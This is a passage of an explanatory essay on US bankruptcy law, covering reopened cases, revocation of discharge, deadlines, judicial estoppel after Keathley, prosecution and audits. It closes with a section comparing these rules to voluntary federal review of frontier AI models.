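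Reopening a case does not automatically restore the old trustee. Under Rule 5010, the judge must first find that a trustee is needed to protect the creditors and the debtor or to run the case efficiently. Klein thought that a judge who reopens a case for an unlisted asset and then declines to order a trustee always errs. If the judge orders a trustee, the U.S. Trustee Program chooses the person. In its handbook for trustees, the U.S. Department of Justice allows the original trustee to return if still on the official panel, but warns former trustees not to resume work until they are reappointed.

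The trustee then investigates the asset. If it is a lawsuit, the trustee can pursue it, settle it, sell it, or let the debtor pursue it in return for a share of the proceeds. With the court's approval, the trustee can keep the debtor's own trial lawyer, who already knows the case. A lawsuit that turns out to be nearly worthless can go back to the debtor. If there is likely to be money to distribute, the trustee writes to the old creditors and invites them to file claims.

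Suppose a debtor hid a legal claim that now settles for $200,000, and her old debts total $50,000. The lawyer who won the settlement takes $70,000 in fees and expenses. Every creditor files a proof of claim. Five years have passed since the petition, and interest at an assumed 4 percent a year adds $10,000 to the debts.

Section 326(a) caps the trustee's commission at 25 percent of the first $5,000, 10 percent of the next $45,000, 5 percent of the amount from there to $1 million and 3 percent of anything more, according to Counsel Stack's *11 U.S.C. § 326*. Congress did not change these percentages when it doubled the flat fee in 2026. The commission depends on what the trustee pays out to everyone except the debtor, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Arizona noted in a dispute over a trustee's fee. Here the trustee pays out $130,000, with $70,000 going to the lawyer and $60,000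 to the creditors. The maximum commission is therefore $1,250 plus $4,500 plus $4,000, or $9,750.

| Where the $200,000 goes | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Lawyer's fee and expenses | $70,000 |
| Trustee's commission | $9,750 |
| Old debts | $50,000 |
| Interest on the old debts | $10,000 |
| Surplus for the debtor | $60,250 |

The debtor receives nothing until the trustee has paid the expenses and all the creditors' claims in full, with interest from the date of the petition. She still receives $60,250 from a claim she hid under oath. Defendants regularly object to this, and the objection gets stronger with time, as creditors die, go out of business or lose interest. If creditors holding only $20,000 of the debts filed claims, her surplus would rise to about $98,000.

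Montali replied that a surplus of this kind comes from the merits of the lawsuit, not from the debtor's failure to list it. The figures partly support his view. If she had listed the claim and the trustee had pursued it at once, she would have received about the same amount, or slightly more because less interest would have built up. If the court refused to reopen the case and the state court dismissed the suit, the defendant would keep the whole $200,000 and the creditors would get nothing.

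But his reply does not deal with deterrence. If nobody had discovered the bankruptcy, the debtor would have kept $130,000 after paying her lawyer. Being caught reduces that to $60,250, roughly what she would have received if she had disclosed the claim. A debtor who expected no other penalty would therefore have a financial incentive to hide the claim. Montali answered that other penalties exist, including criminal prosecution and sanctions from the court that hears the lawsuit. Judicial estoppel may also stop her from collecting the surplus.

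A court can keep the debtor from receiving a surplus by capping the trustee's recovery at the amount needed to pay the creditors and the expenses. The creditors lose nothing, but the defendant, who may have caused the injury, keeps the rest. New York City asked for such a cap in Narcisse's case. Lord refused because she had found that he left out the claim innocently, so he could keep whatever remained after the trustee paid his $8,847.16 in debts and the costs of the case.

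## When the discharge itself can be revoked

Reopening a bankruptcy case gives creditors a chance to collect from the missing asset, but the debtor's old debts stay discharged. In the First Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *The Cadle Company v. Rolf Andersen* (2012), Judge Haines repeated the panel's earlier warning that reopening "determines nothing with respect to the merits" of any later request.

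Anyone who wants to revoke the discharge has to sue the debtor by filing a complaint, which starts a separate lawsuit in the bankruptcy court, with its own evidence and, if necessary, a trial. Reopening the case takes only a motion, which is a request made within the bankruptcy case. Judge Glenn cancelled Heriberto Velez's discharge on a motion to reopen, without the separate lawsuit.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 727*, only the trustee, a creditor or the U.S. Trustee (the Justice Department official who supervises trustees) can sue to revoke a discharge. A company the debtor is suing can do so only if the debtor also owes it money. The statute doesn't list the debtor. The judge who refused to reopen Yolanda Lopez's case had asked whether she would give up her discharge voluntarily, but Montali's panel expressed no opinion on whether that would be allowed.

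If the person suing proves one of the four grounds in section 727(d), the judge must revoke the discharge. But judges read the grounds narrowly. They resolve doubts in the debtor's favour because the discharge is central to the fresh start that bankruptcy offers, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Ohio explained in *Holmes v. Helbling* (2008).

### The four grounds

The first ground is fraud in obtaining the discharge. The person suing must prove that the court would have refused the discharge but for the fraud, according to the Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re Mai Hoang Tran and Danny Le* (2025). Hiding an asset can meet this test, but forgetting one can't, because section 727(a) denies a discharge to debtors who knowingly swear to false schedules or conceal property to cheat their creditors. Edward Elliott, a debtor in California, left his home out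 of his schedules and lied about where he lived, and his trustee found out only months after the discharge.

The person suing must also have learned of the fraud after the discharge, and must have diligently investigated any suspicions they had before it. A creditor who catches the debtor in a lie while the case is open has to object then.

The second ground covers a debtor who acquires property that belongs to the estate, or becomes entitled to it, and "knowingly and fraudulently" fails to report it or hand it over. It applies no matter when the person suing found out. Bruce Thunberg's ex-wife owed him $30,000 every December under their divorce settlement. He let his trustee believe that secured creditors were entitled to all of it, privately arranged for her to pay two instalments early, and spent some of the money on himself. In FindLaw's *In re Bruce E. Thunberg*, the First Circuit, the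 federal appeals court for most of New England, acknowledged that he had mostly avoided outright lies but upheld the revocation because the trial judge could reasonably infer fraud from a pattern of evasion and silence. Thunberg's payments to the estate shortly before trial did not change the outcome.

A debtor can also lose the discharge by disobeying the court, whether by refusing to testify after receiving immunity from prosecution or by failing to pay a fairly small sum. Shatia Feacher owed her bankruptcy estate part of her tax refunds and agreed to a court order to repay $2,920.23 by May 2022. She defaulted, and the court revoked her discharge in December 2022. She finished paying in 2025 and asked for the discharge back. Judge Wanslee of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Arizona refused in *In re Shatia Ronishe Feacher* (2026), because paying late did not change the fact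 that she had disobeyed the order. Creditors had also been entitled to rely on the revocation for three years, and restoring the discharge could expose any who had tried to collect to accusations of violating it.

Congress added the last ground in 2005, for debtors whose filings the government audits. It applies if a debtor cannot satisfactorily explain a material misstatement the auditors found or a failure to hand over records they requested, even if no one proves that the debtor meant to deceive.

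None of the grounds depends on the value of the missing asset. Feacher lost her discharge over less than $3,000, while Lopez kept hers after omitting a claim she valued at many times that amount. If an AI law followed this model, a developer's conduct would determine whether it lost its protection from penalties, regardless of how dangerous the undisclosed capability turned out to be.

### The deadlines

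Section 727(e) sets the deadlines for filing a complaint.

| Ground | Last date to sue |
|---|---|
| Discharge obtained through fraud | One year after the discharge |
| Estate property fraudulently unreported or not handed over | One year after the discharge or the closing of the case, whichever is later |
| Disobeying the court | One year after the discharge or the closing of the case, whichever is later |
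| Failing to explain an audit problem | None stated |

Feacher received her discharge on November 27, 2020, so the deadline for a fraud suit was November 27, 2021. She did not agree to the repayment order until the following month. But her case stayed open until March 2025, so the trustee had plenty of time to sue her for disobeying the order. Thunberg's trustee also sued too late for the fraud ground, sixteen months after the discharge.

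The alternative deadline is much less useful when a case closes almost immediately after the discharge. Lora Yakubova, who sold jewellery in Manhattan's Diamond District, filed for bankruptcy in April 2024 and listed assets worth $250. She received her discharge on September 17, 2024, and the case closed three days later. Anyone suing on any of the first three grounds therefore had until September 17, 2025. When a debtor hides assets well enough that the trustee reports nothing to distribute, the case will usually close just as quickly, so creditors tend to have the least time to sue when the concealment was most successful.

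Some judges, including Haines in *Andersen*, have counted a full year from the closing date. The statute does not add a year to that date, and the creditor in *Andersen* was too late under either reading.

The Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure's *Rule 9024. Relief from a Judgment or Order* lets bankruptcy courts, like ordinary civil courts, set aside a judgment for reasons such as fraud or newly discovered evidence. The rule allows more time for motions to reopen a case, but a complaint to revoke a Chapter 7 discharge must meet the deadline in section 727(e). A creditor who misses that deadline cannot avoid it by asking the judge to set aside the discharge order as an ordinary judgment.

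### Matthew Kneer's house

The difference between the two procedures mattered to a creditor in a Pennsylvania case. Matthew Kneer filed for bankruptcy in October 2019 and received his discharge on February 6, 2020. His case closed four days later, and his creditors received nothing. Kneer had not listed his former landlord, Izak Farbiarz, as a creditor, although Farbiarz held a court judgment against him for $23,469.79. Farbiarz said he did not hear about the bankruptcy until October 2020.

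Farbiarz also said Kneer had misdescribed a Virginia house he owned with his mother. The schedules gave its address as 8715 Spiller Street and its value as $28,000. The house was at 875 W. Spiller Street, and Farbiarz put its value at $139,000, with no mortgage.

On January 28, 2021, nine days before the deadline for a revocation suit, Farbiarz asked the court to reopen the case. His motion asked for corrected schedules, a chance to file his claim and a trustee to deal with the house. At the hearing on March 5, 27 days after the deadline, he added that he wanted the discharge revoked.

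Judge Frank of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania refused to reopen the case in *In re Matthew Kneer* (May 2021) for a suit to revoke the discharge, because any complaint would be too late. He left open the other part of the request, which was to administer the house.

Farbiarz argued that a new complaint should count as filed on the date of his January motion. In ordinary lawsuits, a party who amends a complaint can sometimes keep the original filing date. Frank replied that a motion to reopen and a suit to revoke a discharge are separate proceedings, so a complaint in the suit cannot amend the motion.

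He also considered whether fairness might require an exception. In *Fresquez*, a New Mexico case, a creditor had asked for revocation within the year but had wrongly filed a motion instead of a complaint. That court accepted a later complaint because the debtors already knew from the motion exactly what the creditor wanted and why. Farbiarz had moved only for administration of the house, so Kneer had no warning within the year that his discharge was at risk.

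A Tennessee court had ruled more strictly in *Karr v. Pankey (In re Pankey)* (Counsel Stack), holding that a motion to reopen cannot meet the deadline "no matter how specific it may be". Frank did not have to choose between the two decisions because Farbiarz would have lost under either.

Frank pointed out in a footnote that Farbiarz probably had not needed to reopen the case to sue, because he could have filed a complaint while it was closed. Yakubova's two largest creditors filed this way on September 12, 2025, five days before their deadline. They held a judgment of $877,902 against her and her company over jewellery they had supplied. Yakubova argued that the complaint had no legal effect because her case was still closed.

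In *In re Lora Yakubova*, decided in April 2026, Judge Bentley of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the debtor's argument that creditors must reopen a closed case before suing to revoke the discharge. He found little earlier authority on the point. Nothing in the Code requires creditors to reopen the case first, and requiring it would make little sense, because nobody can sue to revoke a discharge before the debtor receives it and many courts close Chapter 7 cases within days of the discharge. Bentley also reopened the case, because the creditors had produced invoices and Yakubova's own Instagram posts suggesting that she owned valuable jewellery she had not listed. He has not yet decided whether she committed fraud, which she denies.

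If the wrong address meant that Kneer had not properly listed the house, his share still belonged to the estate and could still be sold to pay creditors. The former trustee did not want to sell it, citing possible taxes, exemptions and doubts about how much creditors would receive. Frank let Farbiarz try to prove that a sale would benefit creditors and that the trustee's refusal was unreasonable.

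### Late discovery and other ways around the deadline

Most courts refuse to delay the start of the one-year period in section 727(e) until creditors discover the fraud, although creditors often argue for this. Courts call such a delay equitable tolling and allow it for many other federal deadlines if the person suing was diligent.

Haines explained why in *Dale Hadlock v. Steven & Sandra Dolliver* (2000), a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Maine. The Dollivers owed Hadlock $57,116. Hadlock alleged that they had transferred land to relatives for too little money in 1996, two years before they filed for bankruptcy. They received their discharge in November 1998. About a year later, two daughters gave their father's land back on similar terms. Hadlock had the bankruptcy case reopened in March 2000 and sued in July, eight months after the deadline.

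Haines assumed Hadlock's allegations were true and still dismissed the suit. He reasoned that the fraud ground applies only to people who discover the fraud after the discharge, yet Congress started the one-year filing period on the date of the discharge. He concluded that Congress had already considered late discovery and decided not to allow extra time for it. The wording of the second ground better supports an extension, but Haines rejected one there too.

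Hadlock also relied on *Peebles*, a Massachusetts decision that let a trustee sue nearly three years after the discharge. That court reasoned that a case cannot validly close while the debtor is hiding assets, so the deadline that depends on closing had never passed. Haines pointed out that the Code allows courts to reopen cases to administer assets, which implies that a case can close with some assets still undistributed. He also asked whether hiding something as minor as a compact disc would keep a case open, as hiding a car would.

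The creditor in *Andersen* had a more sympathetic argument. The Cadle Company, which Rolf Andersen owed about $1.2 million, asked to reopen his case less than two months after his September 2009 discharge. The bankruptcy judge wrongly refused, and Cadle did not win its appeal until January 2011. It sued in March and asked the panel not to count the time the case had wrongly stayed closed. Haines called this request "equitable tolling in masquerade". Cadle could have filed its complaint without waiting for the appeal. The result is harsh, since a creditor might reasonably believe it has to reopen a case before suing in it. A creditor who suspects fraud can avoid this by filing the complaint before arguing about reopening.

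The law is slightly less settled in the western states. In *Weil v. Elliott* (2017), a trustee sued to revoke Elliott's discharge about fifteen months after it was granted, and he did not object that she was late. The Ninth Circuit ordered the bankruptcy court to reinstate the revocation. It held that the deadline is a defence debtors can lose by not raising it, and does not limit the bankruptcy court's power to hear the case. It left open whether late discovery can extend the deadline. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware has since held that judges cannot extend the deadline even if it does not limit their power to hear the case, and refused to reopen a case for a late suit.

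Even if the Ninth Circuit eventually allows extensions, they will probably be rare. In *Tran*, Chaowalit Koopongskul tried to revoke a couple's discharge fourteen years after it was granted, saying he had only just discovered that they had concealed a 2005 property sale. He was the buyer in that sale, and he had known about the bankruptcy since April 2010. The Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel held that he had not been diligent and that nothing extraordinary had prevented him from suing. The bankruptcy forms had also not required the couple to disclose the sale.

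### Why the limit is so short

The one-year limit for fraud dates back to the Bankruptcy Act of 1898, as Judge Christen noted in a separate opinion in *Elliott*. Its main purpose is to let debtors rely on the discharge. A person who must worry for ten years that old debts might return does not have much of a fresh start. People who deal with the debtor afterwards rely on the discharge too. A bank that makes a car loan two years after the discharge assumes that the borrower's wages will not go to earlier creditors.

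Evidence also gets worse with time. A revocation suit usually depends on what the debtor knew when signing the schedules and on when the creditor first suspected something. After ten years, either fact is much harder to establish than who owns a house. This helps explain why the law sets no deadline for reopening a case to collect an asset but allows only a year to sue over fraud in obtaining the discharge.

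The obvious objection is that the rule rewards skilful liars. Haines wrote in *Dolliver* that "the more clever the fraudulent debtor", the better the chance of escaping punishment. A year is also not long to hide something from a trustee who is paid so little to look for it. Lopez's employer raised her missing claim nineteen months after her discharge, when a fraud suit would have been too late even if she had lied.

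Haines answered that bankruptcy has to end at some point, and Congress chose that point. Haines also argued that a dishonest debtor can lose more than the discharge, because a trustee can still recover the hidden asset and prosecutors can still bring criminal charges. A creditor the debtor never listed may also be able to sue for a ruling that the debt it is owed survived the bankruptcy. Bentley held that this kind of claim has no deadline.

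However, recovering the asset does not fully replace revocation. Suppose a debtor owes $100,000 and hides a bank account containing $30,000. If her creditors discover it ten months after her discharge, they can take the account and, if they prove fraud, also pursue her for the other $70,000, ignoring costs. If they discover it after fourteen months and her case has closed, they can take the account but generally cannot collect the rest from her wages. If she has spent the money by then, reopening the case may bring them very little.

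## Honest omission, concealment and the penalties for each

Revoking a discharge for fraud requires proof that the debtor lied, and a missing asset alone does not prove that. Courts often have to decide why a debtor left something out, frequently outside the bankruptcy court. For example, a debtor sues over an injury, and the defendant finds the old bankruptcy and asks the judge to dismiss the lawsuit because the debtor never listed the claim as an asset.

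The defendant relies on judicial estoppel, a judge-made rule that stops a party from winning on a position that contradicts one it took earlier. On this view, a debtor who swore to the bankruptcy court that she had no claims against anyone has lost the right to bring one. Mount Sinai made this argument against the Aranas. Many courts make an exception for honest mistakes, but until June 2026 they disagreed sharply about how a debtor could show that a mistake was honest.

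### Thomas Keathley's accident

Thomas Keathley and his wife filed for Chapter 13 bankruptcy in Arkansas in December 2019. In April 2020 the court approved a plan to repay their creditors in full over five years, without interest. In August 2021 Keathley had a car accident in Mississippi with a driver who worked for Buddy Ayers Construction. He hired an injury lawyer, told his bankruptcy lawyer that he intended to sue, and sued the company that December. Neither he nor his bankruptcy lawyer told the bankruptcy court about the claim.

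In a Chapter 7 case, an injury claim from an accident after the petition would have belonged to Keathley alone. A Chapter 13 estate also includes property the debtor acquires while the case is open, so Keathley's creditors had an interest in the claim.

In March 2023 the company asked the trial judge to rule in its favour because of the omission. Keathley immediately amended his schedules. He swore that, after speaking to his bankruptcy lawyer, he "believed [he] had done everything [he] needed to do", and the lawyer swore that Keathley had gained nothing from the omission.

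The judge ruled for the company anyway. He was bound by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which accepted an omission as a mistake only if the debtor did not know the facts behind the claim or had no potential motive to hide it. Keathley knew about his accident, and he had a potential motive because creditors who heard about the lawsuit might have asked for interest. A lawyer for the Chapter 13 trustee then swore that debtors in that district commonly report such claims only shortly before a settlement, and that earlier notice would not have affected the Keathleys' bankruptcy, but the judge refused to reconsider.

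The Fifth Circuit upheld the ruling in 2025. Judge Haynes agreed only because precedent required it, and wrote that there was evidence of an "honest mistake".

In *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Construction, Inc.* (June 11, 2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Fifth Circuit's test. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called it "too rigid" because it kept judges from considering any other evidence that the omission was innocent. She also found it too broad because it treated almost every omission as deliberate. Debtors nearly always know the facts of their claims and stand to gain by hiding them from creditors. The Fifth Circuit had itself acknowledged that debtors who omit a claim almost always meet its motive requirement.

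Judges must now consider all the circumstances of the omission. Five other federal appeals courts already used a broader test like this one, while the Tenth Circuit used much the same test as the Fifth.

Jackson did not list factors, but Keathley's evidence suggests that it is likely to matter what the debtor told his lawyer, how quickly he corrected the schedules, what he stood to gain and what other debtors in the district normally do. Wildy Narcisse, whose brain injury made planned deception unlikely, would probably do well under this approach. Errol Dicks, who denied having any claims while his lawsuit was under way, would find it harder to show that his omission was honest.

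Jackson's objection would also apply if a regulator used the Fifth Circuit's test on AI developers. A developer nearly always has a commercial motive to leave a dangerous capability out of its application, so a motive would be very weak evidence of concealment. Knowledge would be a more useful test for developers than it is for debtors, because a developer may not know what its model can do.

### Who loses when a court bars the claim

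Judicial estoppel punishes the debtor by releasing the defendant, who may have caused the injury and was never misled by the debtor's schedules. It can also hurt the creditors, to whom the debtor was supposed to be honest.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this point in a separate opinion. If Keathley had won damages, the money could have paid his creditors interest or repaid them sooner, but ending his lawsuit ruled that out. His creditors were still due to get their principal back under the plan, whereas creditors in a Chapter 7 case with no other assets can lose everything they might have recovered.

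The argument for barring such lawsuits is deterrence. The Seventh Circuit has reasoned that judicial estoppel "raises the cost of lying" and so encourages debtors to fill in their schedules truthfully. The argument is serious because reopening the case and paying the creditors may leave a dishonest debtor about as well off as if she had disclosed the claim at the start.

Sotomayor replied that the bankruptcy court has better ways to punish a debtor. It can impose sanctions, change the repayment plan, refuse the discharge in some cases or refer the debtor to prosecutors. It can also convert a Chapter 13 case to Chapter 7, so that a trustee can pursue the lawsuit for the creditors. Judicial estoppel only lets a court dismiss the lawsuit. She doubted that estoppel is ever fair while the bankruptcy is open, even if the debtor lied.

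She conceded that the answer might differ long after the discharge, as in the cases of Yolanda Lopez and the Aranas. But creditors can lose out in those cases too, if the court hearing the lawsuit dismisses it before the bankruptcy is reopened and a trustee takes over the suit. A judge who learns of an old bankruptcy would do better to pause the lawsuit and let the bankruptcy court decide whether to reopen the bankruptcy.

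Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, questioned whether federal courts have any authority to use judicial estoppel. He traced it to an 1857 decision in Tennessee and found no basis for it in any statute or federal rule of civil procedure. Under an older doctrine, equitable estoppel, a party must show that its opponent made the earlier statement to it, that it relied on the statement, and that the opponent's change of position harmed it. Buddy Ayers had no part in Keathley's bankruptcy. According to Thomas, the Supreme Court has apparently enforced judicial estoppel only once, in 2001, against New Hampshire, which had taken the opposite position in an earlier case against the same opponent, Maine.

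The U.S. Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that judicial estoppel can apply to bankruptcy omissions and that a mistake can excuse them. Only three justices expressed doubts about using the doctrine, and Sotomayor's were mainly about open cases. Kuney, in *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Construction*, reports the columnist Bill Rochelle's suggestion that the Court "may have killed judicial estoppel in bankruptcy and everywhere", but the opinion does not go that far.

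The Court also left open whether the defendant must show that the debtor acted in bad faith, and whether Chapter 13 debtors have a continuing duty to report new assets. Lower courts disagree about that duty, but both sides in *Keathley* accepted that it exists. The justices also did not decide whether Keathley himself had made an honest mistake, and they sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit.

### Losing the discharge or an exemption

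If a lie is discovered before the discharge, the bankruptcy court can refuse to grant it. The U.S. Trustee Program brought 575 actions to deny a Chapter 7 discharge in fiscal year 2025 and reported a success rate of 99 percent. The debts at stake totaled about $583 million.

In one of the Program's cases, a restaurant owner in the St. Louis area had borrowed $500,000 from the federal Small Business Administration. Before filing for bankruptcy, he emptied his business account and put the cash in a safe. His schedules listed the loan but not the cash. When the Program asked what had happened to the money, he disclosed it and handed it to the trustee. He argued that he had not needed to list the cash because it belonged to the business. The court did not believe him and refused to discharge more than $2.2 million in debts. Keathley had also corrected his schedules only after someone else raised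 the omission, so a late correction does not by itself show whether the omission was honest. The court has to decide whether the debtor's explanation is credible.

A debtor who lies can also lose the exemptions that protect some of his property, but the Supreme Court greatly limited that penalty in *Law v. Siegel*, a 2014 decision about a California homeowner.

Law valued his house at $363,348 when he filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, according to Midpage's *Law v. Siegel* (2014). State law let him keep $75,000 of its value. He reported two loans against the house, one of $147,156.52 and another of $156,929.04. These left only about $59,000, less than the $75,000 he could keep, so selling the house appeared to offer his creditors nothing. The trustee, Siegel, challenged the second loan, and after a long dispute the bankruptcy court found that it was fictitious. Without that loan, about $216,000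 remained, of which roughly $141,000 would go to the estate after Law's exemption and before the costs of a sale.

The bankruptcy court ordered that Law's $75,000 go towards the legal fees Siegel had run up in exposing the fraud. A unanimous Supreme Court reversed the order. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it violated section 522 of the Bankruptcy Code in two ways, as Weil's *The Supreme Court Says, "No Need to Spare the Rod"* explains. The order took away an exemption the section had given Law, and it used exempt money to pay the costs of running the bankruptcy. A court's general power to prevent abuse does not let it override the Code's explicit terms.

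Bankruptcy courts may refuse an exemption only where a statute permits it, according to Willamette Law Online's *Law v. Siegel* (2014). A debtor who hid a bank account may still be able to keep any part of it that exemption laws protect. *Surcharge of Exemption Violated § 522(k)* (2014) notes that the court can sanction a dishonest debtor by ordering them to pay the other side's legal fees. But those fees may be difficult to collect from someone who has just been through bankruptcy.

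### Prosecution

Hiding assets from a bankruptcy trustee is a federal crime under 18 U.S.C. § 152. To prove concealment, prosecutors must show that a bankruptcy case existed and that the defendant "knowingly and fraudulently" hid property from the trustee, the creditors or certain officials. The property must also have belonged to the estate, according to the Justice Department's *Concealment of Property*. A separate offence covers false statements under penalty of perjury, including false schedules. An honest mistake is not a crime under either provision.

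Prosecutors have more time to act than creditors who want to revoke a discharge. The law treats concealment as a continuing offence until the court grants or refuses the discharge, so the time limit for prosecution starts only then, according to Justia's *Concealment of bankrupt's assets* (2021). The usual limit for federal crimes is five years, so a debtor can still face prosecution for about four years after creditors miss their one-year deadline for a fraud suit. Prosecutors do not get this extra time for false statements, even those made to hide an asset, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 869*.

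Few debtors are likely to face charges. The U.S. Trustee Program (2026) reported to Congress that it had made 2,263 criminal referrals in fiscal year 2025. By June 1, 2026, 15 of them had led to charges, prosecutors or investigators had declined 1,248, and 993 were still under review. Tax fraud was by far the most common allegation. 293 referrals involved alleged concealment of assets and 463 involved alleged false oaths or statements, with some involving both.

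The number of charges will probably rise, because such cases usually take more than two years to produce a result. But the six-year record is similar. The Program averaged 2,271 referrals a year, while prosecutors charged only about 40 people a year with bankruptcy crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Crime Referrals Rarely Result in Prosecutions* (2025). Some of those cases may not have come from referrals. Former prosecutors told Bloomberg that bankruptcy cases are complicated and often get low priority. Many prosecutors' offices also require a minimum loss before they will take a case.

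In one extreme case that reached court, a Wisconsin man claimed in 2022 that he owned no real estate and had one bank account containing $195. He had hidden about $20 million behind dozens of sham trusts and partnerships, and had more than $1 million in cash in a crawl space under his house. In June 2025 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

The low rate of prosecution somewhat weakens Sotomayor's argument. The bankruptcy system has many ways to punish a debtor who hides a lawsuit, but criminal penalties are unlikely in an ordinary case. Losing the discharge is a more realistic threat, provided that someone discovers the omission in time.

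### How omissions come to light

The government's most systematic check is the debtor audit. An outside accounting firm asks the debtor for documents and runs at least two database searches for unreported assets. If it finds a material misstatement, it gives the debtor a chance to explain before reporting the finding to the court, which then notifies the creditors. These misstatements generally involve assets, income or earlier property transfers that the debtor understated or left out.

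The 2005 law that set up the audits calls for random checks on at least one in every 250 individual Chapter 7 and Chapter 13 cases in each district. In fiscal year 2024, the U.S. Trustee Program (2025) selected only about one in 1,330. It also selected cases in which the debtor's income or spending was unusually high for the district.

| Fiscal year 2024 | Completed audits | Audits with a material misstatement | Share |
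|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 308 | 53 | 17% |
| Selected for unusual income or spending | 231 | 57 | 25% |
| Total | 539 | 110 | 20% |

The 343 cases selected at random, one in every 1,330, came from a pool of roughly 456,000. If the completed random audits were representative, nearly 80,000 cases in that pool contained a material misstatement, and the audits found 53 of them. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 308 audits and some of the selected debtors never produced their documents.

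These results do not show how many debtors lied. Of the cases with misstatements, two-thirds involved income and 43 percent involved assets or transfers, with some involving both. About 9 percent of all completed audits therefore found misstatements about assets or transfers. The Program takes no formal action on most findings, often because the debtor has corrected the error or did not intend it. Across all the cases selected that year, it took 14 formal enforcement actions and made four criminal referrals. A debtor who cannot explain a finding satisfactorily can lose the discharge, but audits are so rare that few debtors have much reason to fear one.

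Outside the audits, finding undisclosed assets depends largely on people who know the debtor or have a reason to look. Creditors, neighbours and former spouses send in tips. One official told Bloomberg Government that these are known as "poison pen letters". The U.S. Trustee Program recorded more than 700 public submissions in fiscal year 2025, and more than 120 of that year's criminal referrals drew on a tip.

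Comparing bankruptcy filings with other records can work better than waiting for tips. After the Covid-19 pandemic, prosecutors checked filings against a database of people who had received government business loans. Some borrowers had told the bankruptcy court that they had no business, although the loans required one, which a former prosecutor called "a pretty easy catch". Referrals involving pandemic aid rose from 101 in one year to 420 in the next.

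Hidden lawsuits are unusually easy to discover because the debtor has to pursue them in open court to get any money. The defendant can search public bankruptcy records for the debtor's name, and has a strong financial reason to if the result might end the case. New York City found Narcisse's old bankruptcy in this way or a similar one. Nobody has the same incentive to look for a forgotten savings account or cash in a safe.

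Judicial estoppel therefore rewards defendants for finding omissions that trustees missed, a benefit its critics tend to overlook. *Keathley* may reduce that reward by making dismissal less certain. Defendants will probably keep searching, since a debtor without a good explanation can still lose the case. But the reward also encourages them to wait. Mount Sinai knew about the Aranas' bankruptcy for almost four years before it asked for dismissal, and the thirty creditors could have used that time to pursue their money.

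## What approvals AI models need today, and who can withdraw them

Hardly any government outside China has formally approved a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, so there is usually no approval to reopen the way a court reopens a bankruptcy case.

In the earlier example, a model came out in March, and in June researchers got it to break into well-defended computer systems. Officials' options depend heavily on where the model is sold.

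### The federal review in the United States

US federal law does not require developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs the government to set up a voluntary review. The order concerns "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models pass it, using classified tests.

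A developer can ask whether its model counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get it early. As the order is worded, the 30 days come before those partners get the model, not just before its public launch.

The order does not provide for a decision at the end of the review. Officials need not announce that the model has passed, and the developer need not wait for them to do so. Under section 3(c), the review does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right to sue the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight that does not extend to licensing.

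The order also does not require the developer to state what it knows about the model. It provides for access to the model, which is a bit like a debtor letting the trustee inspect the house instead of filing schedules of assets. Testers with access may find a capability that the developer missed. But if they miss it too and it surfaces months later, there may be no earlier statement to help judge whether the developer was honest.

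Government testing began before the order. Since 2024 an office of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models under public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026. The original agreements covered testing both before and after release, so the center could have examined the March model again in June. However, Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect.

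The details of the new review are in a separate framework. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington the next day to go over it, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it in September. It was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

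Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), such sources described a framework that covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. During the 30 days, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the government less likely to test a different version from the one the public gets.

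The details Axios reported don't cover capabilities discovered after launch. The review also involves officials from across the administration rather than one office, so a researcher who finds a hidden capability might not know whom to contact.

### Whether the review amounts to a licence

Critics argue that the review is not voluntary in practice. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that together the steps amount to one. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model at the government's request. Conner infers that every developer now knows what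 might happen if it refuses a request.

The White House rejects this description. Axios had reported in an earlier *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch. An official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The White House gave CNBC much the same answer later in July. But one of CNBC's sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that the government would in future have to explicitly approve the partners involved in limited early releases.

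The official is right about the order, since a developer that skips the review does not violate it. But the official does not address Conner's point about the possible consequences of refusing a request.

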